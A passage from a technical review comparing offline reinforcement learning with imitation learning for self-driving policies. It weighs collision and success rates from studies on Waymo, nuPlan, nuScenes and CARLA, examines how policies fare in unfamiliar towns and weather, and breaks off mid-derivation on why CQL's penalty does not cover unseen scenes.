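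The two figures are not directly comparable, because Guillen-Perez does not say how the other cars behaved in the test. If those cars replayed the log, the test was harder. The reinforcement learner in the table collided in 8.67 per cent of tests when other cars replayed the log, 1.8 times its rate among cars that braked for it. If the discrete cloned policy got worse by the same factor, it would collide in about 8 per cent of tests. CQL would still be better, but by a factor of about two instead of 7.6. This estimate is rough because the inputs and the number of test scenarios also differed.

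Several features of the weaker baseline may have hurt its performance. It predicted a single acceleration and steering angle by minimising squared error, which tends to average different drivers' reactions. It also received the car's current acceleration and rate of turn, which can lead to the causal confusion described earlier. CQL received the same inputs, but its reward also favoured changing course when necessary. Guillen-Perez also reports that the cloned transformer drove poorly partly because it overfitted its training data.

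A better network had already raised the success rate of cloning from 5.2 to 17.3 per cent. This makes it hard to accept the conclusion that imitation had reached its limit and only a reward could improve performance further.

The cloned policies in Waymax are not especially strong either. The researchers chose simple designs and expected later work could improve them considerably. Policies trained by self-play, in which a policy practises in simulated traffic made up of copies of itself, now do much better. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) reports collision rates of 2.20 per cent for its transformer policy and 0.43 per cent for an earlier self-play system called Gigaflow, again among cars that brake to avoid collisions. Replaying the human drivers' own motion gives 0.61 per cent, because the recorded positions contain small errors. Self-play needs a simulator and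 unlimited practice, so this is not an equal comparison with offline learning, but it does show that collision rates well below 4 per cent are possible.

### The same algorithm with four times the collisions

The result for CQL itself varies too. In *Mining the Long Tail*, a later study by the same researcher, an ordinary CQL policy trained on Waymo's logs collided in 16.0 per cent of tests and left the road in 29.5 per cent, compared with 4.1 and 0.0 per cent in the earlier study.

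Many details changed between the studies. The later policy received five points from the driver's path instead of ten, and its safety penalty depended on distance from other road users instead of time to collision. The weight on CQL's conservative penalty was half as large, and the network was different. The results do not show which of these changes mattered, but the collision rate of CQL on Waymo data clearly depends a great deal on the setup.

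*Mining the Long Tail* mainly tests whether CQL improves when it trains more often on important moments. Ordinary training draws every recorded moment with equal probability, so the policy trains mostly on uneventful driving. The study compares this with several other ways of choosing moments, including using a hand-written danger score and favoring moments when drivers took rare actions.

The best method trained five cloned policies, each on a different 80 per cent of the data, and used each one to predict the driver's action at every recorded moment. It then trained CQL more often on the moments where the predictions differed most.

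| How CQL chose its training examples | Collision (%) | Left the road (%) | Success (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All moments equally | 16.0 | 29.5 | 63.5 |
| More from moments with a high danger score | 8.0 | 20.5 | 74.5 |
| More from moments with rare actions | 6.5 | 16.5 | 79.5 |
| More from moments where the cloned policies disagreed | 5.5 | 15.0 | 81.0 |

Choosing examples by disagreement cut collisions by almost two-thirds without changing the algorithm or the recordings. The ranking of the three better methods is less certain. The paper describes a test on 1,000 scenarios, but every percentage it reports is a multiple of 0.5. That would be natural for 200 scenarios but surprising for 1,000, unless the figures were rounded. In a test of 200, the difference between 5.5 and 6.5 per cent would be two collisions.

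The comparison also lacks a policy trained by cloning alone. A cloned policy might gain just as much from training on difficult moments more often, in which case better sampling would improve both methods without changing the gap between them.

### Learning from simulated crashes

Noguchi and Yamamoto recorded imperfect planners driving in NeuroNCAP and trained a camera-based planner on the recordings, which contain many crashes. A recording stopped when the scene ended or when the car crashed, left the road or strayed from its route. Each of those three failures carried a penalty of 10.

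Such data are a problem for methods that keep the policy close to the recorded behaviour. If the recorded planner drove into a parked car, ordinary behavioural cloning would teach the new policy to do the same. Noguchi and Yamamoto therefore keep the policy close to what they call a *pseudo-expert*, an estimate of what the human driver would have done from the car's current position.

To construct it, they find the two recorded positions of the human driver that are nearest to the car and take the path the human followed from each. They then blend the two paths. If the car is a quarter of the way from one position to the next, for example, the path from the first counts for three-quarters and the path from the second for one-quarter. The planner chooses from 4,096 standard paths, and the one closest to the blended path becomes the pseudo-expert's action, $a_E$. Training increases

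$$\mathbb{E}\left[A(s,a)\log\pi(a|s)\right] + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\pi(a_E|s)\right]$$

where $A(s,a)$ is the amount by which the Q-value of a path exceeds the policy's average. The first term makes paths with above-average values more likely. The second is a cloning term that makes the pseudo-expert's path more likely, and $\alpha$ sets its strength.

Like the expert in DAgger, the pseudo-expert supplies actions for states that the human driver never visited. However, it estimates those actions only from geometry, so it can show how to rejoin the human's path but not whether a human would have braked first for another car now in the way.

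Noguchi and Yamamoto tested the planners on 137 ordinary nuScenes scenes and on 20 emergencies, in which another vehicle blocks the car's lane or approaches from the front or side. The table compares ways of training the same planner, VADv2.

| Training | Collision, ordinary scenes (%) | Route completed, ordinary scenes (%) | Collision, emergencies (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation of human drivers | 73.0 | 34.1 | 65.9 |
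| Imitation of the pseudo-expert | 66.4 | 31.8 | 38.2 |
| Reward plus cloning of the recorded planners | 69.3 | 16.0 | 17.9 |
| Reward plus pseudo-expert, moderately noisy data | 51.1 | 52.8 | 29.9 |
| Reward plus pseudo-expert, data half from random driving | 35.8 | 72.0 | 74.7 |

Noguchi and Yamamoto consider the policy trained on moderately noisy data the best compromise. In emergencies, its collision rate was 36 percentage points lower than that of the policy that imitated human drivers. But imitating the pseudo-expert, without using the reward to choose between paths, accounted for 27.7 of those points. Adding the reward accounted for the other 8.3, a difference that is not very reliable with only 20 emergency scenes.

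The reward made a clearer difference in ordinary driving. Compared with imitating the pseudo-expert, it reduced scenes with a collision from 91 to 70 out of 137 and increased route completion from 31.8 to 52.8 per cent. The best compromise still crashed in more than half of these scenes. UniAD, an older imitation planner, completed slightly more of the route (57.4 per cent) but crashed more often.

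Without the pseudo-expert ($\alpha = 0$), the policy collided in 87.3 per cent of emergencies and completed only 21.6 per cent of its route. Training had started from a planner that already imitated human drivers, so learning from reward alone made it worse. The problem is action shift, because each recorded moment shows the result of only one path and the values of the other 4,095 must be estimated without data. The recorded crashes do not prevent this, because they show the danger only of paths that some planner tried.

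The reward also uses the pseudo-expert, giving the recorded planner a higher score for staying close to it. Without this part of the reward, route completion fell from 46.5 to 26.5 per cent in a version with slightly stronger cloning. The method therefore depends on expert driving in two places, so it would be misleading to treat the result as evidence that learning from rewards works better than imitation.

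### Which failures help?

Noguchi and Yamamoto also trained policies on 21 mixtures of recorded driving, using the same learning method each time. The driving came from the planners VAD and VADv2, with different amounts of noise added to their paths, and from a program that chose paths at random. The table shows some of the results.

| Source of the training data | Route completed, ordinary scenes (%) | Collision, emergencies (%) |
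|---|---|---|
| VAD, low noise | 36.7 | 30.6 |
| VAD, medium noise | 40.7 | 45.0 |
| VAD, high noise | 70.9 | 69.4 |
| VAD, medium and high noise | 46.5 | 28.1 |
| VAD, low, medium and high noise | 47.0 | 51.2 |
| Random driving | 67.0 | 74.2 |
| VADv2, medium noise | 56.5 | 83.1 |

The collision rate in emergencies ranged from 28.1 to 83.1 per cent across the mixtures. That 55-point difference is far larger than the 8 points gained by adding the reward to imitation of the pseudo-expert.

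In general, policies trained on very erratic driving completed more of the route but handled emergencies worse. Noguchi and Yamamoto suggest that this is because the critic judges paths relative to one another. Random driving contains many absurd manoeuvres, such as swerving on a straight road. The critic rates going straight highly by comparison, so the policy learns to keep going even when it should stop. With less noise, the data contain many examples of ordinary driving that ends in a crash, and the critic learns to rate such driving lower.

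They conclude that the best data combine nearly good driving with mistakes from which the car can recover. Their results only partly support this. Data with medium and high noise produced one of the safest policies, but adding low-noise driving, which should have supplied more nearly good driving, raised the collision rate in emergencies from 28.1 to 51.2 per cent. Some of these differences may be due to chance in training. The researchers also compared the mixtures on the same scenes they used for the main results, so the chosen mixture looks better than it would on new scenes.

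These experiments support the idea that a critic can learn something useful from failures. They also show that adding more failures can make a policy more dangerous, and nobody can yet reliably predict which data will help. The results are less relevant to a team with only human logs, because its data would contain neither the crashes nor the erratic driving.

### A strong imitation planner on nuPlan

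Selim and colleagues ran the closest test of what a reward adds to human logs. They trained a cloned policy and two offline reinforcement learners, all with the same network and the same nuPlan recordings. The cloned policy was a *diffusion model*, which produces a path by gradually removing noise from a random one and can therefore represent several ways to drive through the same scene.

The new cloned policy was a strong baseline by published standards. The best earlier planner in the comparison was Flow Planner, which also imitates human drivers. The cloned policy scored about two points higher than Flow Planner in two of six tests and at most about two points lower in the others. Its training data contained the artificial recovery examples described earlier, so it may already have learned to correct some of its own errors.

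One of the reinforcement learners uses a method called Interaction-Constrained Drive Policy (ICDP), which addresses the problem of merging in front of a car that does not slow down. Selim and colleagues measure how much less likely the whole traffic scene becomes when the policy's path replaces the recorded one:

$$\Delta_J = \log\frac{p(\text{recorded path, others' motion} \mid s)}{p(\text{new path, others' motion} \mid s)} = \Delta_E + \Delta_I$$

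$\Delta_E$ is the part due to the car's own path. It compares how common the recorded and new paths are, regardless of the surrounding traffic. $\Delta_I$, the measure given earlier, is the part due to the mismatch with the other drivers. Selim and colleagues call it *interaction distribution shift*.

In the earlier example, the car behind keeps its speed in 80 per cent of the cases where the driver waits and 5 per cent of those where the driver merges, so $\Delta_I$ is 2.77. If 60 per cent of recorded drivers wait and 40 per cent merge, a policy that replaces waiting with merging has a $\Delta_E$ of $\log(0.6/0.4)$, or 0.41. A method that looks only at the car's own path would respond to this 0.41 and miss the much larger $\Delta_I$.

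ICDP estimates $\Delta_I$ with the two classifiers described earlier, one of which takes the surrounding traffic into account. For ideally trained classifiers, the difference between their scores is

$$\log\frac{p(\text{others' motion} \mid s, \text{path})}{p(\text{others' motion} \mid s)}$$

In the example, the car behind keeps its speed in half of all cases. The difference is therefore $\log(0.8/0.5)$, or 0.47, for waiting and $\log(0.05/0.5)$, or −2.30, for merging. Subtracting the second from the first gives 2.77, as before. Both classifiers must train on the same paths from the policy. Otherwise the frequency of those paths does not cancel out, and the result mixes unusual paths with unusual interactions.

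Besides the penalty on $\Delta_I$, ICDP penalises paths that are unusual in themselves and keeps a cloning term throughout training. Five critics estimate each path's value, and the policy uses the average of their estimates minus the standard deviation, which lowers the value of paths for which the estimates vary more.

The table shows average scores out of 100 on three standard sets of nuPlan scenarios. "Replayed" means that other road users repeated their logged movements, and "reactive" means that other vehicles responded to the policy.

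| Scenarios and traffic | Cloning | Plain offline learning | ICDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validation set, replayed | 89.8 | 89.4 | 91.3 |
| Validation set, reactive | 82.4 | 83.4 | 84.3 |
| Hard set, replayed | 78.4 | 78.8 | 78.3 |
| Hard set, reactive | 68.2 | 70.1 | 72.9 |
| Random set, replayed | 92.0 | 90.7 | 93.3 |
| Random set, reactive | 82.7 | 83.0 | 86.3 |

Plain offline learning scored between 1.2 points lower and 1.9 points higher than cloning, with an average gain of 0.3 points. This gain is very small, less than the 0.4-point change in average score across the hard and random sets when ICDP's classifiers were given 64 surrounding road users instead of 48.

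ICDP did best in five of the six tests and scored an average of 2.2 points higher than cloning. Its largest gains, 4.7 and 3.6 points, came in reactive traffic on the hard and random sets. This suggests that offline learning can improve a strong imitation planner if it accounts for the surrounding drivers.

The uncertainty is still considerable. Each score is the average of ten versions of a policy saved at different points in training, with standard deviations between 0.5 and 2.1 points. Averaging avoids choosing a lucky moment to stop training, a problem Fujimoto and Gu found in earlier offline methods. But policies saved from the same training run have much in common, so the standard deviations do not show how much the result might change in a new run.

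Selim and colleagues also drove a full-size truck with ICDP on a snow-covered test track, where it followed other vehicles, dealt with overtaking and drove around bends. The trials show that the planner can run on a real vehicle, but they don't measure the size of the advantage because they include no failure rates and no comparison with a cloned policy.

### Where imitation wins

Standard offline reinforcement learning did much worse than imitation in a test on nuScenes. *CoIRL-AD* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared LAW, a camera-based imitation planner, with several reinforcement learners trained on the same human driving. LAW's planned paths were on average 0.66 metres from the human driver's, and 0.22 per cent of them led to a collision. For CQL, one of the reinforcement learners, the average distance was 4.67 metres and the collision rate was 3.40 per cent.

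Zheng and colleagues attribute CQL's failure to the recordings, which contain almost only good driving, so the critic has no bad outcomes from which to learn the value of alternatives. This is plausible, but the size of the failure suggests a problem with the settings as well. With a large enough conservative penalty, CQL should stay near the human's path, much as cloning does. Kumar and colleagues found that untuned CQL was often no better than cloning on expert data, but that it beat cloning on most tasks once they tuned it. The nuScenes result therefore shows how badly CQL can fail on human logs, but not that a well-tuned version would fail too.

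The test was also open-loop. It checked three seconds of planned driving against the recorded traffic, and the planner never had to respond to the results of its own actions. Human-like paths score well in such a test, which favours imitation.

Zheng and colleagues got better results by combining the two approaches. Their method, CoIRL-AD, trains one policy by imitation and another by reward. The reward-driven policy tries different paths in a learned model that predicts how the scene will develop. Every 100 training steps, the program compares the two policies' rewards. If the gap is moderate, it moves the weaker policy's parameters towards the stronger policy's. If the gap is large, it replaces the weaker policy's parameters with the stronger policy's.

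This reduced the collision rate from 0.22 to 0.18 per cent and the average distance from the human's path from 0.66 to 0.63 metres. On 124 difficult scenes in which either planner had collided, the collision rate fell from 9.16 to 7.28 per cent. When the two policies trained without these comparisons, the critic's estimates grew rapidly and the overall collision rate rose to 0.29 per cent, higher than with imitation alone. Training first by imitation and then by reward gave a collision rate of 4.32 per cent. As in NeuroNCAP, the reward helped only while something kept the policy close to human driving.

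Imitation also compared well with reinforcement learning in Waymax. In log playback, the discrete cloned policy collided about as often as the policy trained by reinforcement learning and left the road far less often. Unlike an offline learner, the reinforcement learner could try actions in a simulator, but its reward only penalized collisions and leaving the road, and a more detailed reward might have helped it.

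On InterPlan, a set of difficult interactive scenarios, ICDP scored slightly higher overall than Flow Planner, at 62.7 to 61.8. It did much better when pedestrians crossed unexpectedly, but when the car had to edge around an obstacle, it scored 51.8 to Flow Planner's 73.0. Its penalties may have caused the lower score by discouraging the unusual paths that such scenarios require, but Selim and colleagues did not test this.

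### Baseline strength and data composition

The gain was largest over the weakest baseline. CQL's collision rate was 7.6 times lower than that of a cloned policy that crashed in almost a third of its tests, while plain offline learning gained 0.3 points over a cloned policy that matched the best published planners. The two studies used different data, rewards and measures, so this comparison alone cannot prove that the baseline caused the difference. The Waymax results give more direct evidence, because changing how the cloned policy represented its actions cut its collision rate from 11.2 to 4.6 per cent. If a study leaves out this kind of improvement, gains that seem to come from the reward may be ones that imitation could have made by itself.

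The comparison would also be fairer if the cloned policy trained on recovery examples, or trained more often on moments where several models disagree. Neither change needs a reward. No experiment on Waymo's logs has yet given CQL and a cloned policy with discrete actions the same examples and inputs, and trained each several times.

The advantage also depends on what the data contains, because a critic can learn from failures that would harm a policy that simply copies them. Offline RL therefore has more to learn from in simulation, where researchers can record as many crashes as they like. In Kumar and colleagues' robot-arm tests, CQL likewise learned better from noisy attempts than from perfect demonstrations. But an imitation method can also use simulated failures if someone supplies a better action for each state, and this accounted for most of the improvement in emergencies in NeuroNCAP.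 Waymo's BC-SAC also combines imitation with rewards, but it trains in simulation, so its results don't show what a policy can learn from a fixed log.

The nuPlan results are the best guide for a company that has only recordings of competent human drivers and already has a good imitation planner. They suggest that offline reinforcement learning would add a few points, mainly in traffic that reacts to the car, and only if the method also accounts for how other drivers behaved. A company with a weaker planner might gain much more, but improving the imitation first could be cheaper and would show how much using a reward could still add.

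## What happens when learned drivers meet new towns, roads and weather?

Most of the experiments described so far tested policies in the same cities their training data came from. A learned driver usually does worse in a new town or new weather, and in one recent simulator test its score was 72 per cent lower. Part of such a drop can occur because the new place is harder for any driver, so the most informative tests compare policies trained there with policies trained elsewhere. Researchers have rarely tested offline reinforcement learning in new places.

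### The standard CARLA test

*CARLA* (Dosovitskiy, Ros and colleagues, 2017) introduced the simulator of that name and a test that many later studies adopted. A policy trains in Town 1, which has 2.9 km of road, in four kinds of weather: a clear day, a clear sunset, daytime rain and the wet period after rain. Researchers then test it in Town 1 and the unseen Town 2, in the training weathers and two new ones, a cloudy day and light rain at sunset.

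The two towns are similar. *End-to-End Urban Driving by Imitating a Reinforcement Learning Coach* (2021) describes Town 1 as having only one-lane roads and T-junctions, and Town 2 as a smaller version with different textures. The buildings and shadows also differ, but the traffic rules and the program that drives the other cars are the same.

Chen, Koltun and Krähenbühl (2021) point out in *Learning to drive from a world on rails* that the physics in the CARLA simulator does not vary with the weather, so rain affects only what the sensors record. A policy that brakes too late for a slippery road could therefore pass a test in simulated rain.

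Dosovitskiy and colleagues trained a camera-based policy to imitate about 14 hours of human driving. In traffic, it reached its destination in 83 per cent of tests in familiar conditions, 82 per cent in new weather, 38 per cent in a new town and 42 per cent when both were new. The new town made no difference on straight, empty roads, but on routes with a single turn success fell from 89 to 59 per cent. The researchers attribute the larger drop in the new town to training data that covered four types of weather but only one town.

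### A stronger cloned policy

Codevilla, López and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*, made the test stricter. Their NoCrash benchmark uses the same two towns but has three levels of traffic and ends a drive at the first serious collision. They trained a model to imitate a program that drove in Town 1, using 10 hours of its recorded driving. They disturbed the steering for a fifth of that time, so the data included recoveries from small errors.

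The table shows the percentage of successful drives, with the variation over three runs of the benchmark.

| Traffic | Familiar | New weather | New town | Both new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 97 ± 2 | 96 ± 1 | 66 ± 2 | 90 ± 2 |
| Regular | 83 ± 0 | 77 ± 1 | 49 ± 5 | 56 ± 2 |
| Dense | 42 ± 2 | 47 ± 5 | 23 ± 1 | 24 ± 8 |

New weather again had little effect, but the new town had a large one. Strangely, on empty roads the policy did better when both the town and the weather were new than when only the town was. Codevilla and colleagues note that earlier studies had the same result. New weather isn't necessarily harder, and both of their test weathers were sunsets, which may have suited this policy in Town 2 better than some of the training weathers did.

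The variation in the table doesn't include differences caused by the random seed used in training. When the researchers trained the same network 12 times with different seeds, the success rate could change by up to 42 per cent in dense traffic. Starting from a network already trained on ordinary photographs reduced this only to 38 per cent, though on empty roads the variation fell from 23 to 4 per cent. Two policies that differed only in their seed failed differently in the new town. One often hit other vehicles, while the other tended to stop for no reason until time ran out.

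More data from Town 1 did not help in Town 2. When the recordings grew from 10 hours to 100, success on empty roads stayed at about 96 per cent in familiar conditions but fell from 91 to 55 per cent when town and weather were both new. The share of drives that ran out of time rose from 4 to 42 per cent. Codevilla and colleagues trace many such failures to causal confusion. A stopped car in the recordings usually stays stopped, so the policy learns not to accelerate when its speed is low.

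The results for red lights diverged in the same way. With the larger dataset, the policy crossed 27 per cent of lights on red in familiar conditions, down from 47 per cent, but 78 per cent in the new town and weather, up from 64 per cent. Testing only in Town 1 would have made the extra data look like a clear improvement.

### Learning values from a world on rails

Chen and colleagues asked whether learning from rewards would work better than imitation under the same shifts. Their method, World on Rails, trains a policy on recorded driving, with no practice. For the NoCrash test, they recorded 270,000 camera frames of an autopilot driving in Town 1, along with lanes, traffic lights and the positions of all road users. They did not keep the autopilot's steering and pedal commands, so the policy had no actions to imitate.

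Like log playback, the method assumes that other road users don't react to the learned car, so only that car's motion needs a model. Chen and colleagues fitted a bicycle model to 2,400 frames of random driving. The model predicts where a steering and pedal command will take the car, given its position, heading and speed.

With the recording and this model, they could solve the Bellman equation directly. If $z$ is the car's own state, $f$ the bicycle model and $r_t$ the reward given the recorded world at time $t$, then

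$$V_t(z) = \max_a\left[r_t(z,a) + \gamma\,V_{t+1}(f(z,a))\right]$$

The calculation starts five steps (1.25 seconds) ahead, with all values at zero, and works backwards. At each step, it tries 28 commands in each of 184,320 possible states of the car, which combine a 96-by-96 grid of positions with five headings and four speeds.

Suppose a car in the middle of its lane gets a reward of 1 per step, a car one metre to the left gets 0.5, and one step of steering brings it back to the middle. With two steps remaining and no discounting, a car on the left gets 0.5 + 1 = 1.5 if it steers back and 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 if it drives straight on. Steering back has the higher value, even though the recorded car never left the middle.

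This method deals with two of the three kinds of unfamiliarity. The bicycle model predicts where an untried action leads, so there is no critic to overestimate its value, and the grid includes off-course states that the autopilot never visited. But computing a reward for any of those states requires an exact map and exact positions. The reward here favours keeping to the target lane, and braking near red lights or other road users.

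The rails assumption is also wrong whenever other drivers respond to the car, for example by making room for it to merge. Selim and colleagues later tried to measure this mismatch. Chen and colleagues accept that the assumption is false but argue that the resulting values are still useful for training.

The last step, *distillation*, turns the values into a policy that needs only a camera image $I$, the car's speed and a route command such as "turn left". Training maximises

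$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_a \pi(a|I)\,Q_t(z,a) + \alpha H(\pi(\cdot|I))\right]$$

The first term makes high-value actions more likely. The second, the entropy $H$ with weight $\alpha$, keeps the policy from committing too strongly to one action. Because the values cover many states, the policy can learn from one recorded moment what to do at every speed. Extra cameras turned 30 degrees to each side show what the road looks like when the car is pointing off course.

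### World on Rails against imitation

Chen and colleagues compared their policy with Learning by Cheating (LBC), the best imitation method on NoCrash at the time. LBC first trains an imitation policy that receives exact information about the surroundings, then trains a camera policy to copy it. Both methods used the same recordings and the extra cameras. The table gives the percentage of successful drives in empty, regular and dense traffic.

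| Conditions | LBC: empty / regular / dense | World on Rails: empty / regular / dense |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 89 / 87 / 75 | 98 / 100 / 96 |
| New town | 86 / 79 / 53 | 94 / 89 / 74 |
| New weather | 60 / 60 / 54 | 90 / 90 / 84 |
| Both new | 36 / 36 / 12 | 78 / 82 / 66 |

When both town and weather were new, success averaged over the three levels of traffic fell from 84 to 28 per cent for LBC and from 98 to 75 per cent for World on Rails. New weather hurt LBC more than the new town did, except in dense traffic, which reversed the order seen in 2019. Chen and colleagues used a later version of CARLA, and they say its more complex visuals make new weather harder.

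Some of the robustness came from an extra training task, in which both policies learned to label parts of the image, such as road and vehicles. Without this task, World on Rails succeeded in 46 instead of 76 per cent of drives on empty roads in the new town and weather. Training at every speed also helped, but without it World on Rails still scored 78, 62 and 48 per cent in the new town and weather, far above LBC. The computed values therefore probably account for part of the lead. The two methods also controlled the car differently, and the study does not report how much results varied between training runs.

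The drop in the new town is harder to interpret because Town 2 may have more difficult traffic. Chen and colleagues also tested a planner that received exact positions and searched for new actions at every step, so it did not depend on training images or streets. In dense traffic, its success rate fell from 72 per cent in Town 1 to 47 per cent in Town 2. A policy trained by online reinforcement learning in all the towns, including Town 2, fell from 63 to 33 per cent. World on Rails lost 22 points, less than either of these systems, so unfamiliarity may explain little of its loss.

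The same question applies to red lights. On empty roads in familiar weather, World on Rails ran none in Town 1 and 10.7 per hour in Town 2, while LBC went from 1.4 to 8.5. But the policy that had trained in Town 2 went from 3.3 to 62, so the lights there may be hard to recognise even with practice. NoCrash counts running a red light as a failure only if it leads to a crash, so its success rates omit the other violations.

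### Failures on longer routes

*End-to-end Methods for Autonomous Driving in Simulation*, a Carnegie Mellon University thesis (Huang, 2021), examined how World on Rails failed on the longer routes of the CARLA Leaderboard, a benchmark with staged incidents such as a vehicle running a red light. In 43 of 140 runs, the car left its route and the run ended. On one motorway route, it took the same exit every time, a tenth of the way along, despite the command to continue. On another, it had to turn left into a queue of traffic but turned right and followed the moving cars.

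Several failures came from looking only 1.25 seconds ahead. A yellow light lasted about three seconds, so for the first 1.75 seconds the calculation did not include the coming red light. Fast cross-traffic caused a similar problem. A car crossing at 15 m/s covers only 19 metres in 1.25 seconds, so one 30 metres away can appear harmless. Huang also found that the computed value of braking was close to zero at some red lights, so a policy trained on it would learn to drive on.

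Chen and colleagues trained their Leaderboard policy in all eight public towns, so many of these failures probably had little to do with unfamiliar places. A better camera network would not have corrected a wrong value or a short horizon. On one route, however, the car had no collisions by day but hit several vehicles after dark, which suggests a problem with perception.

### Did the car misread the scene or choose badly?

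In a new place, a camera policy may fail to recognise the road, or it may recognise the road and still drive badly. Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2017) saw the first problem in one of their drivers, which used a neural network to find the road and obstacles, and hand-written rules to drive. In traffic, its success rate was 77 per cent in Town 1 but 24 per cent in Town 2, with the same rules in both. They found that the system worked well when the network could identify a drivable path and failed completely when it could not.

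Rain can have a similar effect. *Salience-Invariant Consistent Policy Learning for Generalization in Visual Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trained camera policies by reinforcement learning at clear noon on a CARLA motorway, then measured how far they drove without a collision. In heavy rain, that distance fell by 35 per cent for a standard policy and by 31 per cent for the paper's own method, which was designed to handle changes in appearance. The results varied a lot between runs. Perception may not have caused the whole loss, because the study describes some of its test surfaces as slippery, although Chen and colleagues say the physics stays the same.

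Planning can fail even when perception is perfect. In *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations*, Wang, Rahmani and colleagues (2026) cloned policies from nuPlan recordings and gave them the positions of nearby vehicles and roads directly instead of camera images. In closed-loop tests in Singapore, a policy trained in Boston reached its goal 42 per cent of the time, and one trained in Singapore 55 per cent. Since both drove in the same city, the 13-point difference cannot be due to Singapore being harder.

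The Boston policy left the road in 36 per cent of tests, ran out of time in another 20.5 per cent and collided with other vehicles in only 3.9 per cent. For the reverse transfer, Wang and colleagues show a policy from Singapore, where traffic keeps left, drifting into the oncoming lane in Boston and crashing head-on. It received the correct lanes and vehicle positions, but it had learned to drive on the left.

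Both cloned policies were weak because each learned from only eight hours of driving. A planner trained on far more data might transfer better. Wang and colleagues also trained the Boston policy further with rewards, by having copies of it drive together in simulated Boston traffic. This improved its driving in Singapore, but much less than the same training on Singapore maps did, so what the policy learned from rewards was also partly specific to the city.

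### Recent tests in new towns and cities

CARLA's Town 13 is one of the hardest current tests. Its 20 routes average 12.4 km, with about 100 staged incidents on each. In *LEAD*, Nguyen, Fauth and colleagues (2025) trained a policy called TransFuser v6 to imitate a rule-based driver, both with and without data from the town. Its score, adjusted for route length and averaged over three training runs, was 14.65 out of 100 with that data and 4.04 without it.

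The policy completed an average of 72 per cent of the route in the first case and 40 per cent in the second. The penalty factor for infractions, adjusted for distance, was about the same, so the main difference was how far the car got. Because both the images and the road layout changed with the town, the result does not separate perception failures from planning failures. On short routes in towns from its training data, the same policy scored 95 out of 100.

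The choice of towns can make generalisation look easy or nearly impossible. In *InDRiVE* (2025), a policy trained in Town 1 averaged 76 per cent success there and 73 per cent in Town 2. In *DriveVLM-RL* (2026), three reinforcement learners trained in Town 2 averaged between 5.8 and 14.3 per cent across four unseen towns, and did worst on a large motorway layout and in a town with roads on several levels. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) lists many studies that rely on Towns 1 and 2, the same pair as in *InDRiVE*.

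Performance also drops on real camera data. *CityGen* (2026) notes that the standard nuScenes test trains and evaluates planners on both Boston and Singapore, so it does not measure how they perform in a new city. *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving* (2026) trained the planner SparseDrive on Boston alone. Its planned paths were on average 0.61 metres from the human driver's in Boston and 1.06 to 1.32 metres in three districts of Singapore.

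The share of SparseDrive's plans that led to a collision rose from 0.01 per cent in Boston to between 0.10 and 0.51 per cent. The Boston rate is too small to calculate reliably how many times higher the new rate was, but *RoCA* (2025) found a similar new rate, above 0.42 per cent, for another planner moved from Boston to Singapore. Both tests were open-loop, so they could not show whether a policy would gradually drift off an unfamiliar road.

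Unfamiliar events can also make a policy drive worse in familiar places. Selim and colleagues' ICDP scored about 22 points lower on InterPlan than on the nuPlan validation set in reactive traffic. The two suites contain different scenarios, so the gap is only a rough measure of how much the unusual events lowered the score.

### Offline reinforcement learning in an unseen town

Very few offline reinforcement learning studies test driving in a new town, and even fewer test it in new weather. World on Rails is unusual in comparing its method with imitation learning under both conditions.

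In *DiDrive*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran a rare recent test of standard offline methods. They trained their own method and six others on 1.1 million recorded steps from CARLA's Town 3, a complex town with a roundabout and tunnels. Four-fifths of the data came from expert policies and the rest from random exploration. They then tested the policies in Town 3 and in Town 5, which has a grid of multi-lane roads. A drive counted as a success if the car did not crash or leave the road within 1,000 steps.

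The table shows results from 100 drives per town with 60 other vehicles. Diffusion-QL and QGPO combine a critic with a diffusion model that proposes actions.

| Method | Success, Town 3 (%) | Success, Town 5 (%) | Distance, Town 3 (m) | Distance, Town 5 (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IQL | 33 | 58 | 237 | 264 |
| CQL | 74 | 70 | 245 | 145 |
| TD3+BC | 72 | 35 | 238 | 251 |
| Diffusion-QL | 77 | 66 | 222 | 199 |
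| QGPO | 9 | 49 | 103 | 58 |
| DiDrive | 85 | 81 | 254 | 283 |

In the new town, CQL drove 41 per cent less far and its average reward fell by 58 per cent, although its success rate looked good. Guo and colleagues conclude that it became too timid on unfamiliar roads. QGPO's success rate rose while its distance fell to 58 metres, so it may have avoided crashes mainly by barely moving.

IQL's improvement suggests that Town 5 may be easier in some respects, which makes the other changes hard to interpret. TD3+BC's results are also odd, because its success rate halved while its average reward increased fivefold. Guo and colleagues did not train a second set of policies on Town 5, so there is no equivalent of the Town 13 comparison.

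The policies received vehicle positions, lane information and lidar features instead of camera images, so the study does not test how they handle glare or rain on a lens. Its baselines also do not include plain behavioural cloning. DiDrive's small drop, from 85 to 81 per cent, is encouraging, but a good imitation policy trained on the expert part of the same data might have done as well.

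## Why does caution about unfamiliar actions not protect against unfamiliar scenes?

Offline reinforcement learning methods are cautious about actions missing from the log. This works in situations like those in the log, where the critic can compare an untried action with recorded ones. The log has no actions for an unfamiliar scene, so the critic's values and the policy's choices are both extrapolated from other places. Experiments with games mostly support this argument, though rewards did help in new environments in some recent ones.

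### Where the penalties apply

CQL computes its penalty only at states in the log, where it lowers the values of actions that drivers rarely took. Kumar and colleagues limited the penalty to these states because a Bellman backup only looks up values in states that the log contains, so a wrong value anywhere else can't spread through training. But their guarantee against overestimation also covers only states in the log.

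TD3+BC, BCQ and IQL have the same limit because they all rely on recorded actions, which exist only in logged states. Even ICDP's penalty for interaction distribution shift compares paths within recorded scenes.

Training still affects the critic's output in new scenes, because a neural network uses the same parameters everywhere. The penalty just doesn't control that effect. A very simple critic shows why:

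$$Q(s,a) = u_a + v_a\,x(s)$$

Here $x(s)$ measures how far the road ahead bends around a central island, and the critic learns the numbers $u_a$ and $v_a$ for each action. If every junction in the log is a right-angle crossing, $x$ is zero throughout training. The gradient of CQL's penalty with respect to $v_a$ is then

$$(\text{softmax share} - \text{logged frequency}) \times x(s) = 0$$

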